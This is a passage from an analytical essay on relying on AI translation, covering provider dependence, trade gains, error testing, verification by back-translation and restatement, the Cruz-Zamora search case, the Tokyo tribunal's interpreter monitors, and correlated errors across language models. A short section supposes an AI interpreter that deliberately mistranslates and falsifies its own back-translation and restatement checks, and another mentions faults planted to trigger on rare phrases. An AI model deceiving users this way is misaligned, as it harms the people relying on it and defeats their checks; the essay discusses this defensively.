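Sanctions can cut a particular customer off from a service. In May 2025, the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court. A court that hears witnesses in many languages would have good reason to worry about also relying on an American company for translation.

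Even organisations with strong reasons to avoid a foreign provider sometimes depend on one. Biel cites a 2026 investigation into a Russian intelligence unit whose use of Google Translate allowed American law enforcement to intercept records of what the unit was processing.

How easily a user can switch translation services depends on the language. Someone who needs Spanish can change to DeepL, Microsoft or any of the main chatbots within a minute. Google covers almost 250 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages. For some of the smaller ones it may be the only decent commercial service, and thousands of other languages have none.

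Sales figures are a poor guide to this dependence. Colliander reports an estimated $1.4 billion in direct sales of machine translation in 2025, but that figure excludes general AI subscriptions, and free services bring in no sales. GII Research lists Google, Microsoft, Alibaba and Tencent among the main companies. It also says that the American company TransPerfect bought Unbabel, a Portuguese firm with its own translation model, in August 2025.

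Smaller providers still exist, such as Tilde, a Latvian company that has built a language model for European languages. In 2022, Meta released a translation model for 200 languages that anyone can download and run. Nobody else can switch off a copy that a hospital runs on its own computer, though its translations may be worse than those of a newer online service.

Small languages face a further danger because translation software is trained on online text that other software has written. In 2025, Wikipedia decided to close its Greenlandic edition. Its main editor, Kenneth Wehr, had found that people who did not speak the language had written most of the articles, often by pasting in machine translations. A company collecting Greenlandic training text would have found those articles.

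Tran (2026) argues in *The Trans-Babelism Paradox* that something similar could happen to major languages, as shared systems push everyone towards common phrases and patterns that come largely from English. This is plausible, but Tran gives no measurements. Major languages also have millions of people who write in them without translating.

### More trade, from slightly better titles

The best evidence for the benefits of a shared system comes from eBay. In 2014, the company replaced Bing Translator with its own software to translate item titles between English and Spanish. According to the World Economic Forum (2020), the share of Spanish titles that expert judges accepted rose from 82% to 90%.

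Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu, in *Does machine translation affect international trade?*, found that eBay's machine translation raised exports on the platform by 10.9%. Their 2018 draft put the increase at 17.5%, but they published the lower figure. MIT's *When machine learning packs an economic punch* compares the effect to making the world 26% smaller, since distance also discourages trade.

This is strong evidence because the researchers could compare countries where eBay changed the software with countries where it didn't. It also supports centralisation, since one company changed one program and every seller benefited without doing anything. But a buyer who sees a photograph and can return the item doesn't need a perfect title. We can infer less from this result about contracts or medical advice, where one wrong word can do more harm than many correct ones do good.

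Later figures are less reliable. Tilde reports that purchases from Lithuania and Estonia doubled on the Latvian marketplace Andele Mandele after it introduced automatic translation in October 2025. Tilde sold the software, and without a comparison nobody can tell how much sales would have grown anyway. The WTO estimates that AI could raise world trade by 34 to 37% by 2040, but that estimate covers every use of AI, including higher productivity and trade in AI services.

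Frey expects the largest gains in poorer countries, where a small firm in Nairobi or Dhaka could bid for foreign contracts without hiring a translator. The Financial Times points out that many people in such countries earned money from online office work, including translation, and AI now threatens those jobs. Both effects are probably real, but the new contracts may not go to the people who lose work.

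### Finding a fault once and fixing it everywhere

If a human interpreter learns that he has been mistranslating a word, his colleagues may go on making the same mistake for years. A company can correct a shared system for all its users, including those who never knew there was a problem. *More on AI Translation* (languagehat, 2025) quotes a translator who once received a Spanish document about "asthma of the hip" because Google Translate had translated HIP, the abbreviation for a health insurance plan, as the body part. When she later gave ChatGPT the same phrase, the abbreviation was unchanged in the translation.

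A company can also test software far more thoroughly than anyone can test a person. If a translator makes no dangerous errors in n test passages, the true error rate p could still be above zero. The usual method is to find the highest p that would produce a clean test at least 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large.

The trained Arabic interpreter in the hospital speech study made no dangerous errors in 14 passages, but the interpreter's true error rate could have been as high as 19%. To show that dangerous errors occur in fewer than one passage in 10,000, a person or program would have to translate about 30,000 passages without making one. No interpreter could complete a test that long, but a program could do it overnight and repeat it after every update.

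People would still have to mark the test, because automatic scores can miss serious errors. Marking 30,000 passages at two minutes each would take 1,000 hours. At $50 an hour, that would cost $50,000 for one language, or about $12.5 million for all of Google's. These are rough figures, and specialist texts would cost more, but a large company could afford it. The marking would also take far fewer bilingual people than the translation industry employs, though the company would have to find them for every language.

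Testing will miss faults that appear only in circumstances the testers didn't think of, including any that someone planted to be triggered by a rare phrase. A gradual release can catch some of these. If a company gives a new version to 1% of users first, a fault that would have ruined 1,000 conversations ruins ten. Google admitted that a gradual release could have caught the fault behind its 2025 outage.

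But gradual release works only if somebody in the first group notices a problem. Suppose one affected conversation in 1,000 leads to a report. Releasing an update to 1% of conversations would then produce about ten reports on the first day in a language with a million conversations a day, but it would take about 100 days to produce one report in a language with 1,000 conversations a day.

Fixing errors also has limits. ChatGPT was still giving its dangerous Chinese translation of "drop" in the earthquake instructions six months later. And a correction helps only future users. The company could warn people who received the faulty translation, but not if it has deleted their conversations, as privacy would normally require.

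### What would decide between the two cases

The most useful figure would be how long serious errors last in each language, from the day a company releases them to the day it corrects them. If Spanish errors last days and Somali ones last months, the argument for central repair holds only for Spanish. Companies could measure this by putting harmless errors into a test version and seeing how long users take to report them.

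It would also help to know which model translates each conversation, not just the brand of the earphones. Five apps that use the same model belong in the bottom row of the table. Even five separately built models may share some faults if they learned from the same text. Competition protects users only if the competing systems make different mistakes and users can switch quickly when one stops working.

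The case for shared systems already looks stronger for the major languages, because many people can spot errors, several companies compete, and the gains in trade and access are large. For a language with one provider and few bilingual readers, a fault in the shared system could last a long time, and users would have no alternative if the service ended. A hospital with many Somali patients should therefore keep paying its Somali interpreters, even if it no longer needs as many for Spanish.

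## Verification: how someone who knows one language can check a translation

Most people who use translation software do so because they cannot read one of the two languages, and they have nobody to ask whether the translation is right. A doctor who works with a Somali interpreter is an exception, because she or he can ask the interpreter whether a leaflet is translated correctly.

*Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on what people do in this position, with 452 visitors to Planet Word, a language museum in Washington, D.C. Each visitor helped a fictional Spanish speaker find something she had lost in the museum. They read four of her messages in Spanish with an English translation, judged whether the translation seemed right, and chose which of two pictures showed the place she described.

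The first and last translations were accurate, but the middle two had errors. In one message, the woman wrote that she had stepped on letters and signs in many languages, which pointed to a decorated floor near a lift. The translation began "Write letters and signs", which suggested a wall of sticky notes instead.

The 36 visitors who knew Spanish well noticed the errors. The 353 who knew some Spanish noticed awkward English but not changes of meaning. The 63 who knew no Spanish didn't notice either kind of error, although other English speakers had spotted the awkward phrases without seeing the Spanish. In the researchers' statistical model, a misleading error cut the odds of choosing the right picture to about a ninth, so someone who would otherwise be right nine times in ten would be right only about half the time.

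Translation errors did not significantly affect people's confidence in their choices. Xiao and colleagues conclude that people who knew no Spanish relied on bad translations because they did not know what else to do, not because they believed them. This is plausible, but the task left them little choice, since they had to pick a picture and could not ask a bilingual person for help. If the conclusion is right, warning people that software makes mistakes will achieve little unless they also have a way to check.

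Showing the original beside the translation is not enough for checking it. In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) had 306 people rate translations with the original on the same screen. Some versions were easy to read, and others kept more of the original's content. People gave higher ratings to the versions that kept more content when the text was a simple story, but not when it was difficult literary or philosophical prose.

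### "Can I find the car?"

At about three in the morning on 21 September 2017, Kansas state trooper Ryan Wolting stopped a car with a suspended registration. The driver, Omar Cruz-Zamora, spoke very little English, and Wolting spoke no Spanish. Wolting typed questions into Google Translate on his laptop, and Cruz-Zamora read the Spanish on the screen.

Murguia (2018), the judge in *United States v. Cruz-Zamora*, describes what followed. Wolting learned that Cruz-Zamora was on his way to see an uncle and had $7,700 in cash in the car. He then typed "Can I search the car?" or "Can I search your car?" and pointed two fingers at his own eyes and then at the car. According to Wolting, Cruz-Zamora said "yeah, yeah go" and told him not to steal the money. Wolting found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine.

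Google Translate turned "Can I search the car" into *¿Puedo buscar el auto?*, which means "Can I look for the car?" When someone put the Spanish back into Google Translate, it produced "Can I find the car". This check, called back-translation, takes a few seconds and would have given Wolting a reason to rephrase the question, perhaps as "May I look inside your car?"

Instead, he judged the translations by the answers. He testified that he could not check the Spanish but felt that Cruz-Zamora's replies were "appropriate". An interpreter who reviewed the recording counted nine times when Cruz-Zamora said he did not understand.

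The car's camera recorded what Cruz-Zamora said, but nobody had a record of what Wolting typed or what appeared on the screen, so the court could not establish which question Cruz-Zamora was answering when he said "Yeah... Go. Yes." His remark about the money suggests that he may have understood, but the prosecution had to prove that he had clearly consented.

The prosecution also argued that Wolting had relied on Google in good faith, and that someone who doesn't speak Spanish could never tell whether an interpreter, human or machine, was accurate. Murguia replied that Wolting had more reliable options, and that relying on the software to get consent for a search without a warrant was not reasonable. In its *Memorandum and Order* of 4 June 2018, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas barred the prosecution from using the drugs as evidence.

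A Texas court had reached the opposite result a year earlier, although the officer had used almost the same Spanish words. He had also asked in English and pointed at the boot of the car. The driver had then opened it, which was much better evidence of understanding than a "yes".

### Errors that disappear on the way back

Back-translation would have exposed the problem in Kansas, but it can also make a bad translation look good. If a program translates "tit for tat" word by word, the result is nonsense in the other language, but translating that nonsense back word by word restores the English idiom. Oksanen (2026), in *INVAR-Agri*, cites this idiom from early research on the method.

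A good translation can also look wrong when it is translated back. *Tiene fiebre* is correct Spanish for "She has a fever", but it doesn't need a word for "she", so the program may well translate it back as "He has a fever". A doctor who sees this might reject a sentence that the patient's mother would have understood.

Suppose that one translation in ten contains a serious error, that back-translation exposes 80% of these errors, and that 20% of good translations also look odd when translated back. A clean result then lowers the risk of a serious error from 10% to about 3%, and an odd result raises it to about 31%. If back-translation exposes only 30% of the errors, a clean result lowers the risk only to almost 9%.

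Errors are more likely to stay hidden when the same system translates in both directions. If it has learned to pair the wrong words, it will probably pair them the same way when translating back. It also tends to produce common sentences, so it may turn a slightly garbled translation of "take one tablet twice a day" back into the familiar instruction. A chatbot user should at least start a new conversation before translating back, because otherwise the chatbot can repeat the original English from earlier in the conversation.

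Oksanen measured how many translation errors can disappear in back-translation. He planted 5,332 errors, such as "300 hours" for "30 hours" or "should" for "must", in farm machinery manuals translated into 24 languages. A small language model translated the altered sentences back into English. He then trained the model on ten other manuals from the same manufacturer and repeated the test.

Training made the model less useful for checking translations. Excluding deleted conditions, the share of errors that remained visible in the English fell from 87% to 67%. For obligations weakened from "must" to "should" or "may", it fell from 94% to 30%. But the model's COMET score for translation quality rose from 80.0 to 84.9, so a manufacturer who relied on that score would have picked the version that hid more errors.

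This happened because manuals reuse a lot of text. In the two manuals Oksanen used for testing, 69% and 42% of the passages appeared word for word in the training manuals. The trained model often reproduced the English sentence it had learned instead of translating the altered one. Large commercial models have probably learned many standard leaflets, licences and contracts, so their translations of such texts might hide errors too, but Oksanen did not test these models.

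### What a quality score can miss

A quality estimation program takes in the original and the translation and outputs a score, without needing a correct translation for comparison. Developers usually train it on translations that people have rated, so that it predicts the rating a person would give. Some programs also highlight the words they identify as likely errors.

Savoldi, Ramponi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Translation in the Hands of Many* that the raw scores mean little to most users. One widely used program gives scores between −1 and 1. When researchers converted its scores into plain labels for doctors, a score above 0.101 meant the translation was consistent with the original, and a score below 0.072 meant it had lost significant parts. Users would be unlikely to guess that such a small difference mattered so much. Savoldi and colleagues also report that users would rather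 receive a warning than have the software withhold a doubtful translation.

Quality estimation is poor at detecting translations that read fluently but reverse the meaning. One of Oksanen's manuals says that the electrical supply "must not be connected" while someone fits the lights. A translation that says it "may be connected" is grammatical, on topic and correct in almost every word, so a program that predicts overall quality can easily give it a high score. Oksanen cites a test in which even a strong program missed deleted negatives and words replaced by their opposites.

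A program trained to look for dangerous differences can do much better. Oksanen trained the same small model on examples with planted errors and had it compare each English sentence directly with its translation. Its detection rate, again leaving aside deleted conditions, rose from 22% to 90%. It was weakest on changed units, finding only 62% of them. A simple rule that compared the numbers and units in the two texts caught those, but it also flagged harmless differences in how people write them.

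False alarms are the main problem with the trained checker. It flagged 3.4% of the sentences that Oksanen had not altered. In a manual of 1,000 sentences, five of them with a serious error, the checker would catch four or five errors and also flag about 34 other sentences. Only someone who reads the language could tell which alerts were real. When Oksanen, who reads Finnish, examined a sample of the alerts on real Finnish translations, most were false.

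### Doctors who could not read Chinese

Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, tested whether a quality label or a back-translation helps doctors decide which machine translations to give to patients. They showed 65 doctors, none of whom knew Chinese, 28 sentences from real hospital discharge instructions with Google's Chinese translations. The doctors decided on each translation first without help, then again with one of the two aids.

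The researchers scored each decision by the doctor's confidence, adding points for correct decisions and subtracting them for wrong ones. Quality labels raised the average score from 11.2 to 19.6. Back-translation barely changed it, from 7.9 to 8.6.

But back-translation exposed more of the errors that could harm a patient. These are the shares of doctors who made the right decision about four of the sentences:

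| Instruction | Risk from the translation | With back-translation | With a quality label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drink fluids to stay hydrated | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| The surgeons drained your knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Take two antibiotics, with doses | High | 94% | 53% |
| You have epilepsy, with three drugs to take | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |

Doctors with back-translations did worse overall because they were worse at recognising adequate translations. The quality labels, by contrast, missed some dangerous errors. Of nine translations that could cause at least moderate harm, the program labelled two as consistent with the original. Back-translation was arguably the better tool despite its lower score, because in a hospital accepting a bad translation can harm a patient, while rejecting a good one usually just means calling an interpreter. The translations date from 2023 or earlier,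 and the researchers deliberately chose many difficult sentences, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often current software makes such errors.

### Should I share this with my neighbour?

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, compared more kinds of help. They asked 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish to imagine they had a Spanish-speaking neighbour during the Covid-19 pandemic. Each participant saw 20 pieces of health advice with Spanish translations and decided whether each translation was safe to share or needed review by a bilingual person. They made each decision twice, once alone and once with one of four kinds of help.

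The most elaborate was a table of questions and answers. A language model wrote questions about the English original and answered them twice, once from the original and once from a back-translation of the Spanish. For the seller's offer, one question might be "What must the buyer do to get delivery by March?" If the answers were "pay half now" and "nothing", the user would know something had gone wrong.

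| Help | Correct decisions with it | Changed from right to wrong | Wrong before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted errors in the Spanish | 65% | 10% | 26% |
| A written explanation by a language model | 69% | 13% | 18% |
| Back-translation | 72% | 7% | 21% |
| Questions and answers | 77% | 8% | 15% |

Ki and colleagues report that accuracy improved by 18.7% with back-translation, 16.1% with questions and answers, and 9.3% with explanations. The first two improvements did not differ significantly from each other. Highlighting made no significant difference, probably because it marked Spanish words that the participants could not read.

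People did better when they could compare two English texts themselves than when a program gave them its assessment of the translation. The written explanations misled more people than any other help, although participants rated them as helpful as the question table. Even with the table, participants still made the wrong decision almost a quarter of the time, compared with half the time for guessing. In most groups, people were better at recognising good translations than at spotting bad ones.

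The experiment probably makes back-translation look better at catching errors than it is. The researchers planted errors in accurate human translations, and Google then translated the altered Spanish back into English. Google had not made these errors itself, so it did not make matching ones in reverse that would have hidden them. The question table has the same limitation because it also depends on a back-translation.

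Practice mainly helps users who already know some of the other language. In *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), Han, Balepur and colleagues gave 45 people French recordings with machine translations into English. The participants could spend points to have a professional retranslate any sentence, and lost points if they missed an important error. People with good or moderate French learned where the software tended to fail. Those with only basic French did not, and sent more and more sentences to the professional.

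In this experiment, highlighting errors in the English words raised accuracy, but participants relied on the highlights too much and learned less about the software's weaknesses. They learned most with a written transcript of the French. Each combination of language level and aid had only four to seven people, so the comparison between aids is tentative. Participants were also told after each question whether they had chosen well, which rarely happens to someone using translation earphones in a shop.

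### Asking the listener what she heard

In conversation, the simplest check is to ask the listener to repeat the message in her own words. Asking "Do you understand?" is a poor substitute because people say yes to be polite or because they think they have understood. Wolting might have asked Cruz-Zamora, "What am I going to do now?" The answer "look inside my car" would have been good evidence of consent, and "look for a car" would have exposed the mistake.

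In *OUVIA*, Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues (2026) tested a formal version of this check. They had 174 people record requests in English, such as a description of symptoms for a pharmacist, and used four programs to translate them into Portuguese. Portuguese speakers read the translations and answered up to ten questions about each. A bilingual person then marked the answers and gave each translation an overall score. The people who had recorded the requests rated how usable the translations were before and after they learned the results.

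The results made every group of speakers less satisfied. Satisfaction fell most among native Hindi speakers, whose average rating went from 3.76 to 3.35 out of 5. The share of questions answered correctly correlated at 0.63 with the final ratings, compared with 0.56 for the bilingual person's overall score and at most 0.49 for automatic scores. The 0.63 correlation is partly circular, because the speakers knew the answers before they gave their final ratings. But they also knew the overall score, which predicted their ratings less well.

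A speaker can learn more from a few specific questions than from a general verdict. For a business deal, the useful questions are about conditions and exceptions, such as what happens if the buyer pays in April.

An ordinary seller has no bilingual person to check the buyer's restatement, which reaches him through the same interpreter. An honest interpreter may make a second error, but it is unlikely to cancel the first, because the buyer is saying what she believes in new words. Her restatement is therefore a stronger check than translating the same sentence back with the software.

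The parties can check numbers and names with even less help from the interpreter. They can write "15" or "50" on paper, point to a date on a calendar, or type a name and show the screen. A buyer who only repeats "fifty" aloud still relies on the interpreter to translate it. A written figure can be ambiguous, though, since "50%" could be a deposit or a discount.

Users can also test a system in advance with phrases whose correct translation they know, but they tend to choose the wrong phrases. *Machine Translation in the Wild* (2026) describes how people tried out the built-in translator on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media app, with unconventional snippets and symbols. A program that decodes these well may still mistranslate an ordinary message. Users would learn more by asking a bilingual friend to translate ten sentences like the ones they will need, including a negative, a condition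 and a number, and comparing the system's translations with the friend's. Ten correct translations would rule out a very bad system but would still be compatible with an error rate as high as 26%.

### Keeping something to check later

A bilingual person can check a conversation afterwards if both the originals and the translations survive. The Kansas recording preserved only one of the two, and neither of the two professional interpreters who examined it for the court could say what the trooper had asked.

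A later check can settle a dispute or stop a mistake from recurring, though it cannot undo a search or a wrong dose. In *Translate*, a book about translation software in public services, Vieira (2026) discusses a health worwho used such software to add information to a patient's medical record. An error there could mislead every doctor who treats the patient later. He suggests keeping the untranslated words beside the translation, with a note that software produced it. This takes almost no effort, and the next doctor who speaks the patient's language can correct the translation.

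A bilingual person should check a translated leaflet or consent form before anyone uses it. Thousands of people will read the same text, so the check costs little per reader, and readers of a leaflet usually cannot ask what it means.

### How much checking is enough?

Nobody wants to answer ten comprehension questions before buying a coffee. Vieira sorts uses of translation software by how much is at stake and how far people rely on the software to communicate. He labels the four combinations A to D. His scheme does not assign a particular check to each, but the evidence suggests some:

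| Quadrant | Reliance on software | Stakes | Example | Reasonable check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Low | Low | Giving directions while pointing the way | None beyond watching the reaction |
| B | High | Low | Small talk, or saying that an interpreter is coming | Rephrase if the reply seems odd |
| C | High | High | Consent to a search, or explaining a detained patient's rights | Get a human interpreter; if nobody is available, use restatement, written numbers and back-translation, and keep a record |
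| D | Low | High | Instructions that bilingual staff review | A full bilingual check of conditions, doses and negatives |

Vieira stresses that a conversation can move from one quadrant to another. The Kansas traffic stop began in B, when Wolting asked Cruz-Zamora where he was going, and moved to C when Wolting asked to search the car. Murguia made much the same distinction. He accepted that an officer might reasonably use Google Translate to ask for a name or a destination, but not to ask for consent to a search.

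A conversation's move from a routine subject to a risky one is easy to miss because the software works the same way for both. A pharmacist may start with opening hours and be discussing a drug interaction two minutes later. She needs to decide in advance which subjects will make her stop and call an interpreter, because the conversation will seem to be going well when they come up.

Urgency can justify using the software in quadrant C, but not skipping checks that take seconds. Someone in an ambulance may not have time to back-translate every sentence, but can still write down a dose. Vieira also points out that human interpreters are sometimes unqualified or fail to turn up, so refusing to use software is not always safer.

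### If the interpreter means to deceive

All these checks work better against honest errors than against deception, because a dishonest interpreter can also falsify the check. When Macartney protested that he had asked for nothing about religion, Li apparently changed the protest too. An AI interpreter that turned "half" into "sixty per cent" could translate "sixty per cent" back as "half". If the buyer then repeated "sixty per cent" aloud, the interpreter could tell the seller that the buyer had said "half".

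A check can expose deception only if some of the information reaches the parties by a route that the interpreter does not control:

| Check | Honest errors | Deliberate deception |
|---|---|---|
| Back-translation by the same system | Catches many, but can hide its own | Useless if the system falsifies both directions |
| Quality score from the same provider | Catches many bad translations, but often misses a lost "not" | Useless if the provider is dishonest |
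| Restatement through the interpreter | Catches most misunderstandings that the questions cover | Fails if the interpreter changes the answer |
| Numbers in writing, pointing, actions | Catches errors in simple facts | Works, because the other party sees them directly |
| Test phrases | Catches a generally poor system | Fails if the interpreter behaves well on anything that looks like a test |
| Bilingual check of an independent recording | Catches nearly all, but late | Works, if the checker is honest and looks at the right passage |

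An outside program can do the back-translation or scoring instead, though it may not be fully independent of the first system. Even an independent quality score is unreliable for detecting deliberate mistranslation. Swapping "half" and "sixty per cent" leaves a sentence just as fluent, and a program that misses an accidental reversal of meaning can also miss a deliberate one.

The recording has to be independent too. If the only record is a transcript on the provider's computers, a dishonest provider can alter it. An ordinary phone on the table, recording both voices and the translated speech, is enough to prevent this, if everyone agrees and the law allows it.

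Even with a good recording, checking a random sample is more likely to catch repeated distortion than a single lie. If an interpreter distorts 5% of the sentences, a bilingual person who checks 50 at random has a 92% chance of finding at least one distortion. If the interpreter changes one sentence in a conversation of 500, the same check has a 10% chance of finding it. A dishonest interpreter has little reason to change small talk, so the seller and the buyer would do better to have someone check the ten sentences about price, dates and payment.

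## Redundancy: when a second interpreter helps

A second interpreter can catch a mistake before anyone acts on it, while a recording lets a bilingual person find it afterwards. If the buyer had brought her own interpreter, he might have heard the seller's "if" and told her, and she would have known to pay at once.

A second interpreter helps only if it gets right what the first gets wrong. If the seller mumbles the "if" and neither interpreter hears it, their translations will agree, and the buyer will be more confident in a wrong translation.

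Somebody also has to settle disagreements between the interpreters. If one says the March delivery date is firm and the other says it depends on the deposit, the buyer can't tell from the translations alone who is right. But she can ask the seller whether he will still deliver in March if she pays the deposit in April, a question she would have had no reason to ask with only one translation.

### Three layers at the Tokyo trial

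The Tokyo War Crimes Tribunal tried 28 Japanese leaders between May 1946 and November 1948. *Interpreting at the Tokyo War Crimes Tribunal* (Takeda, 2008) describes the tribunal's three-layer interpreting system. Japanese nationals interpreted, and Japanese American monitors sat beside them in the booth and corrected them. A Language Arbitration Board, with one member each from the prosecution, the defence and the tribunal, ruled on disputes, and an American officer announced the rulings.

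The Americans would have preferred their own interpreters, but an earlier trial in Manila had gone badly. Three American officers there refused to take the interpreter's oath because their spoken Japanese was too poor, and the Japanese-American soldiers who replaced them also struggled. The Tokyo tribunal therefore recruited Japanese interpreters, mainly from the Foreign Ministry. Three former foreign ministers were among the defendants, so some of the interpreters worked at the trial of their former superiors.

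No known document gives this as the reason for the monitors. But Takashi Oka, one of the interpreters, told Takeda that the monitoring "was a political matter" and had nothing to do with the quality of the interpreting. The US Army had doubts about the monitors too. All four had gone to school in Japan, and the United States had held three of them in internment camps during the war. Takeda thinks the American officer was probably there partly to watch them.

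### How a correction worked

Speakers paused for the interpreter, which gave the monitor time to step in. On 2 January 1948, the chief prosecutor, Joseph Keenan, questioned Hideki Tojo, the wartime prime minister, about Chinese losses. Keenan cited a figure of 3,800,000 and asked whether it was in addition to the 2,015,000 mentioned before. The interpreter began to ask Tojo whether the larger figure included the smaller one, but the monitor, Lanny Miyamoto, corrected the question before Tojo answered.

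Harder disputes went to the board. Keenan said a general had "secretly" recommended Tojo to the emperor as war minister, which sounded like a conspiracy. The monitor David Akira Itami pointed out that the Japanese document had only the word *naiso*. Tojo insisted that a *naiso* was not secret, and the board changed the translation to "informal recommendation".

Watanabe, in *Interpretation at the Tokyo War Crimes Tribunal*, went through the record of Tojo's cross-examination and counted the errors that the monitors corrected and those they missed. The last row follows from her counts:

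| | Into Japanese, for Tojo | Into English, for the judges |
|---|---|---|
| Passages interpreted | 1,178 | 845 |
| Errors the monitors corrected | 60 | 11 |
| Errors the monitors missed | 34 | 27 |
| Share the monitors caught | 64% | 29% |

The monitors were much better at catching errors in what Tojo heard than in what the judges heard. Takeda suggests that they understood English questions better than the language of the Japanese army and imperial court, and a monitor has to understand the original to correct its translation. The interpreters corrected about 43 of their own errors in the English translation, four times as many as the monitors did. Watanabe considers the missed errors minor and the interpreting fairly good overall.

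### What the hierarchy could not catch

A monitor could also introduce an error. Keenan asked Tojo whether he had advocated peace terms in 1941 while a huge Japanese army occupied much of China. Tojo twice asked for a clearer question. The monitor Sho Onodera rephrased the question and added that the situation was "contradicting". Tojo replied that it was not contradictory at all, so the court heard him deny something Keenan had not said.

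Nobody above Onodera was likely to notice an error. Captain Edward Kraft, who by then announced the board's rulings, had studied elementary Japanese for one year. The interpreters below Onodera could have objected, but they did so only once during Tojo's testimony. One of them, Masakazu Eric Shimada, compared the interpreter to a racehorse and the monitor to its jockey. Takeda concludes that people higher in this hierarchy knew their second language less well.

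Supervisors who knew no Japanese could not judge the monitors' skill by how often they intervened. Of the three monitors who worked on Tojo's testimony, Miyamoto had the weakest Japanese but reworded translations that seemed free of errors about 15 times a session, while Itami, who had the strongest, did so six times. Miyamoto may well have looked like the most careful of the three to the judges.

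The board's rulings were sometimes inaccurate or slow. When it considered *taian*, a word in a Japanese telegram sent before Pearl Harbor, Kraft announced "counter-proposal" and then corrected himself to "opposing proposal". Watanabe thinks the court never got an accurate ruling on the word. Four of the five rulings that Kraft announced during Tojo's testimony came four to sixteen days after the dispute.

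The Nuremberg trial of Nazi leaders had monitors too, but their job was to keep the new system of simultaneous interpreting running smoothly. Interpreters corrected some errors themselves by comparing the daily transcript with a recording. That trial took a little over ten months, compared with two and a half years in Tokyo, where the judges said translation had at least doubled the length of the trial. Most of that delay came from speakers and interpreters taking turns, not from the monitoring. The slower system let a Tokyo monitor correct a question before the witness answered it, which corrections to the Nuremberg transcript came too late to do.

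### Second interpreters today

In diplomacy, each side usually brings an interpreter, and each interpreter can hear the other's work. Because they have different employers, neither has much reason to keep quiet about a change that favours the other side. Witkoff gave up this protection when he relied on the Kremlin's interpreters. Even the possibility of being checked can deter an interpreter, as it did the missionaries who translated the Chinese emperor's edict for Macartney.

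Courts more often use two interpreters because one gets tired. Illinois Courts' *Team Interpreting BenchCard* tells judges that accuracy drops significantly after 30 minutes, often without the interpreter realising. NAJIT (2026), the American association of court interpreters and translators, wants a team whenever simultaneous interpreting lasts more than 30 minutes or turn-by-turn interpreting lasts more than 60. The two interpreters swap every 15 to 20 minutes, and the one not speaking listens for errors and helps with terms.

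NAJIT opposes giving each party its own interpreter, because those interpreters would serve the parties and not the court. This is a good objection to letting a party's interpreter produce the official translation, but a much weaker one to using a "check interpreter", who only listens for one side and reports mistakes to that side's lawyer. The Pro Bono Desk Manual's *Challenging Interpreter Competence* strongly suggests that lawyers who are worried about accuracy hire a check interpreter.

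The judge settles disagreements about a translation, usually without knowing the language. The New York State-Federal Judicial Council's *Interpreters in Federal and New York State Courts* (2025) recommends that a lawyer raise a challenge immediately and that the judge hear it away from the witness and jury. The interpreter may respond, and the challenger has to show that the translation was wrong. Jurors who speak the language must still rely on the official translation.

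A defendant may have trouble proving that he needs a check interpreter without already having one. In *People v. Suarez*, a California case excerpted on the legal research site Alexi, the trial judge refused to provide one because the defendant had not shown a need. But the judge let him tape-record the Spanish-speaking witnesses so that someone could check the interpreting later.

### How often two translators fail together

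Suppose two translators each get a share p of passages wrong. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on p × p of the passages. If they tend to fail on the same passages, both are wrong on

p² + r·p(1 − p),

where r is the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the two always fail together. The second term is the covariance, which measures how much more often they fail together than chance would produce.

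These are the results if each translator gets 2% of passages wrong:

| Correlation r | Both wrong | Chance that the second is wrong when the first is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 0.24% | 12% |
| 0.39 | 0.80% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 1.02% | 51% |
| 1 | 2% | 100% |

Suppose two translators each get one passage in fifty wrong. If their errors are unrelated, the second will also get wrong only one in fifty of the passages that the first mistranslates. That share rises to about half if their errors have a correlation of 0.5.

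But two translators can get the same passage wrong in different ways. If one says "May" for "March" and the other drops the "if", the disagreement warns the buyer that something is wrong. Comparing translations misses only the errors that appear in both. Some kinds of error probably match more often than others. Two translators who misunderstand a rare word may well guess differently, but if both drop the same clause, their translations will have the same gap.

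### Do language models make the same mistakes?

The most direct evidence on translation comes from a study of Pali, the ancient language of Theravada Buddhist scripture. In *From Outliers to Errors*, Metzger, Phophichit and Dhammahaso (2026) had four models translate 1,700 passages: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, xAI's Grok 4.3, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Three other models then judged the 1,203 translations that differed most from published human ones. In one passage, the daughters of the demon Māra promise to capture the Buddha for him, but one translation had them capturing Māra.

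The judges found 150 passages in which at least one of the four models made a major error. Of these passages, 132 had a major error from only one model, 17 from two, one from three, and none from all four. If every translation that the judges did not examine was correct, these counts imply a correlation of only about 0.1 between the models' major errors.

The true figure is probably higher, because the judges examined only 278 of the 600 translations of those 150 passages. Major errors seem to be rare among translations close to the human ones, since one of the researchers found three in a sample of 200, but they may be more common in difficult passages. The AI judges may also have missed errors they would have made themselves, which are the ones models are most likely to share.

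The most common major error was leaving something out, and Grok made 48 of the 52 omissions. Comparing its translations with almost any other model's would have exposed many of them.

Studies of other tasks have found stronger correlations. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies, so using models from two companies does not guarantee different mistakes.

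A standard formula converts this into a number of independent opinions. If n judges have an average correlation of r, together they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Kohli's nine models were worth about 2.2 independent opinions (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39)). Panels of people on the same task were worth about twice as many. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time.

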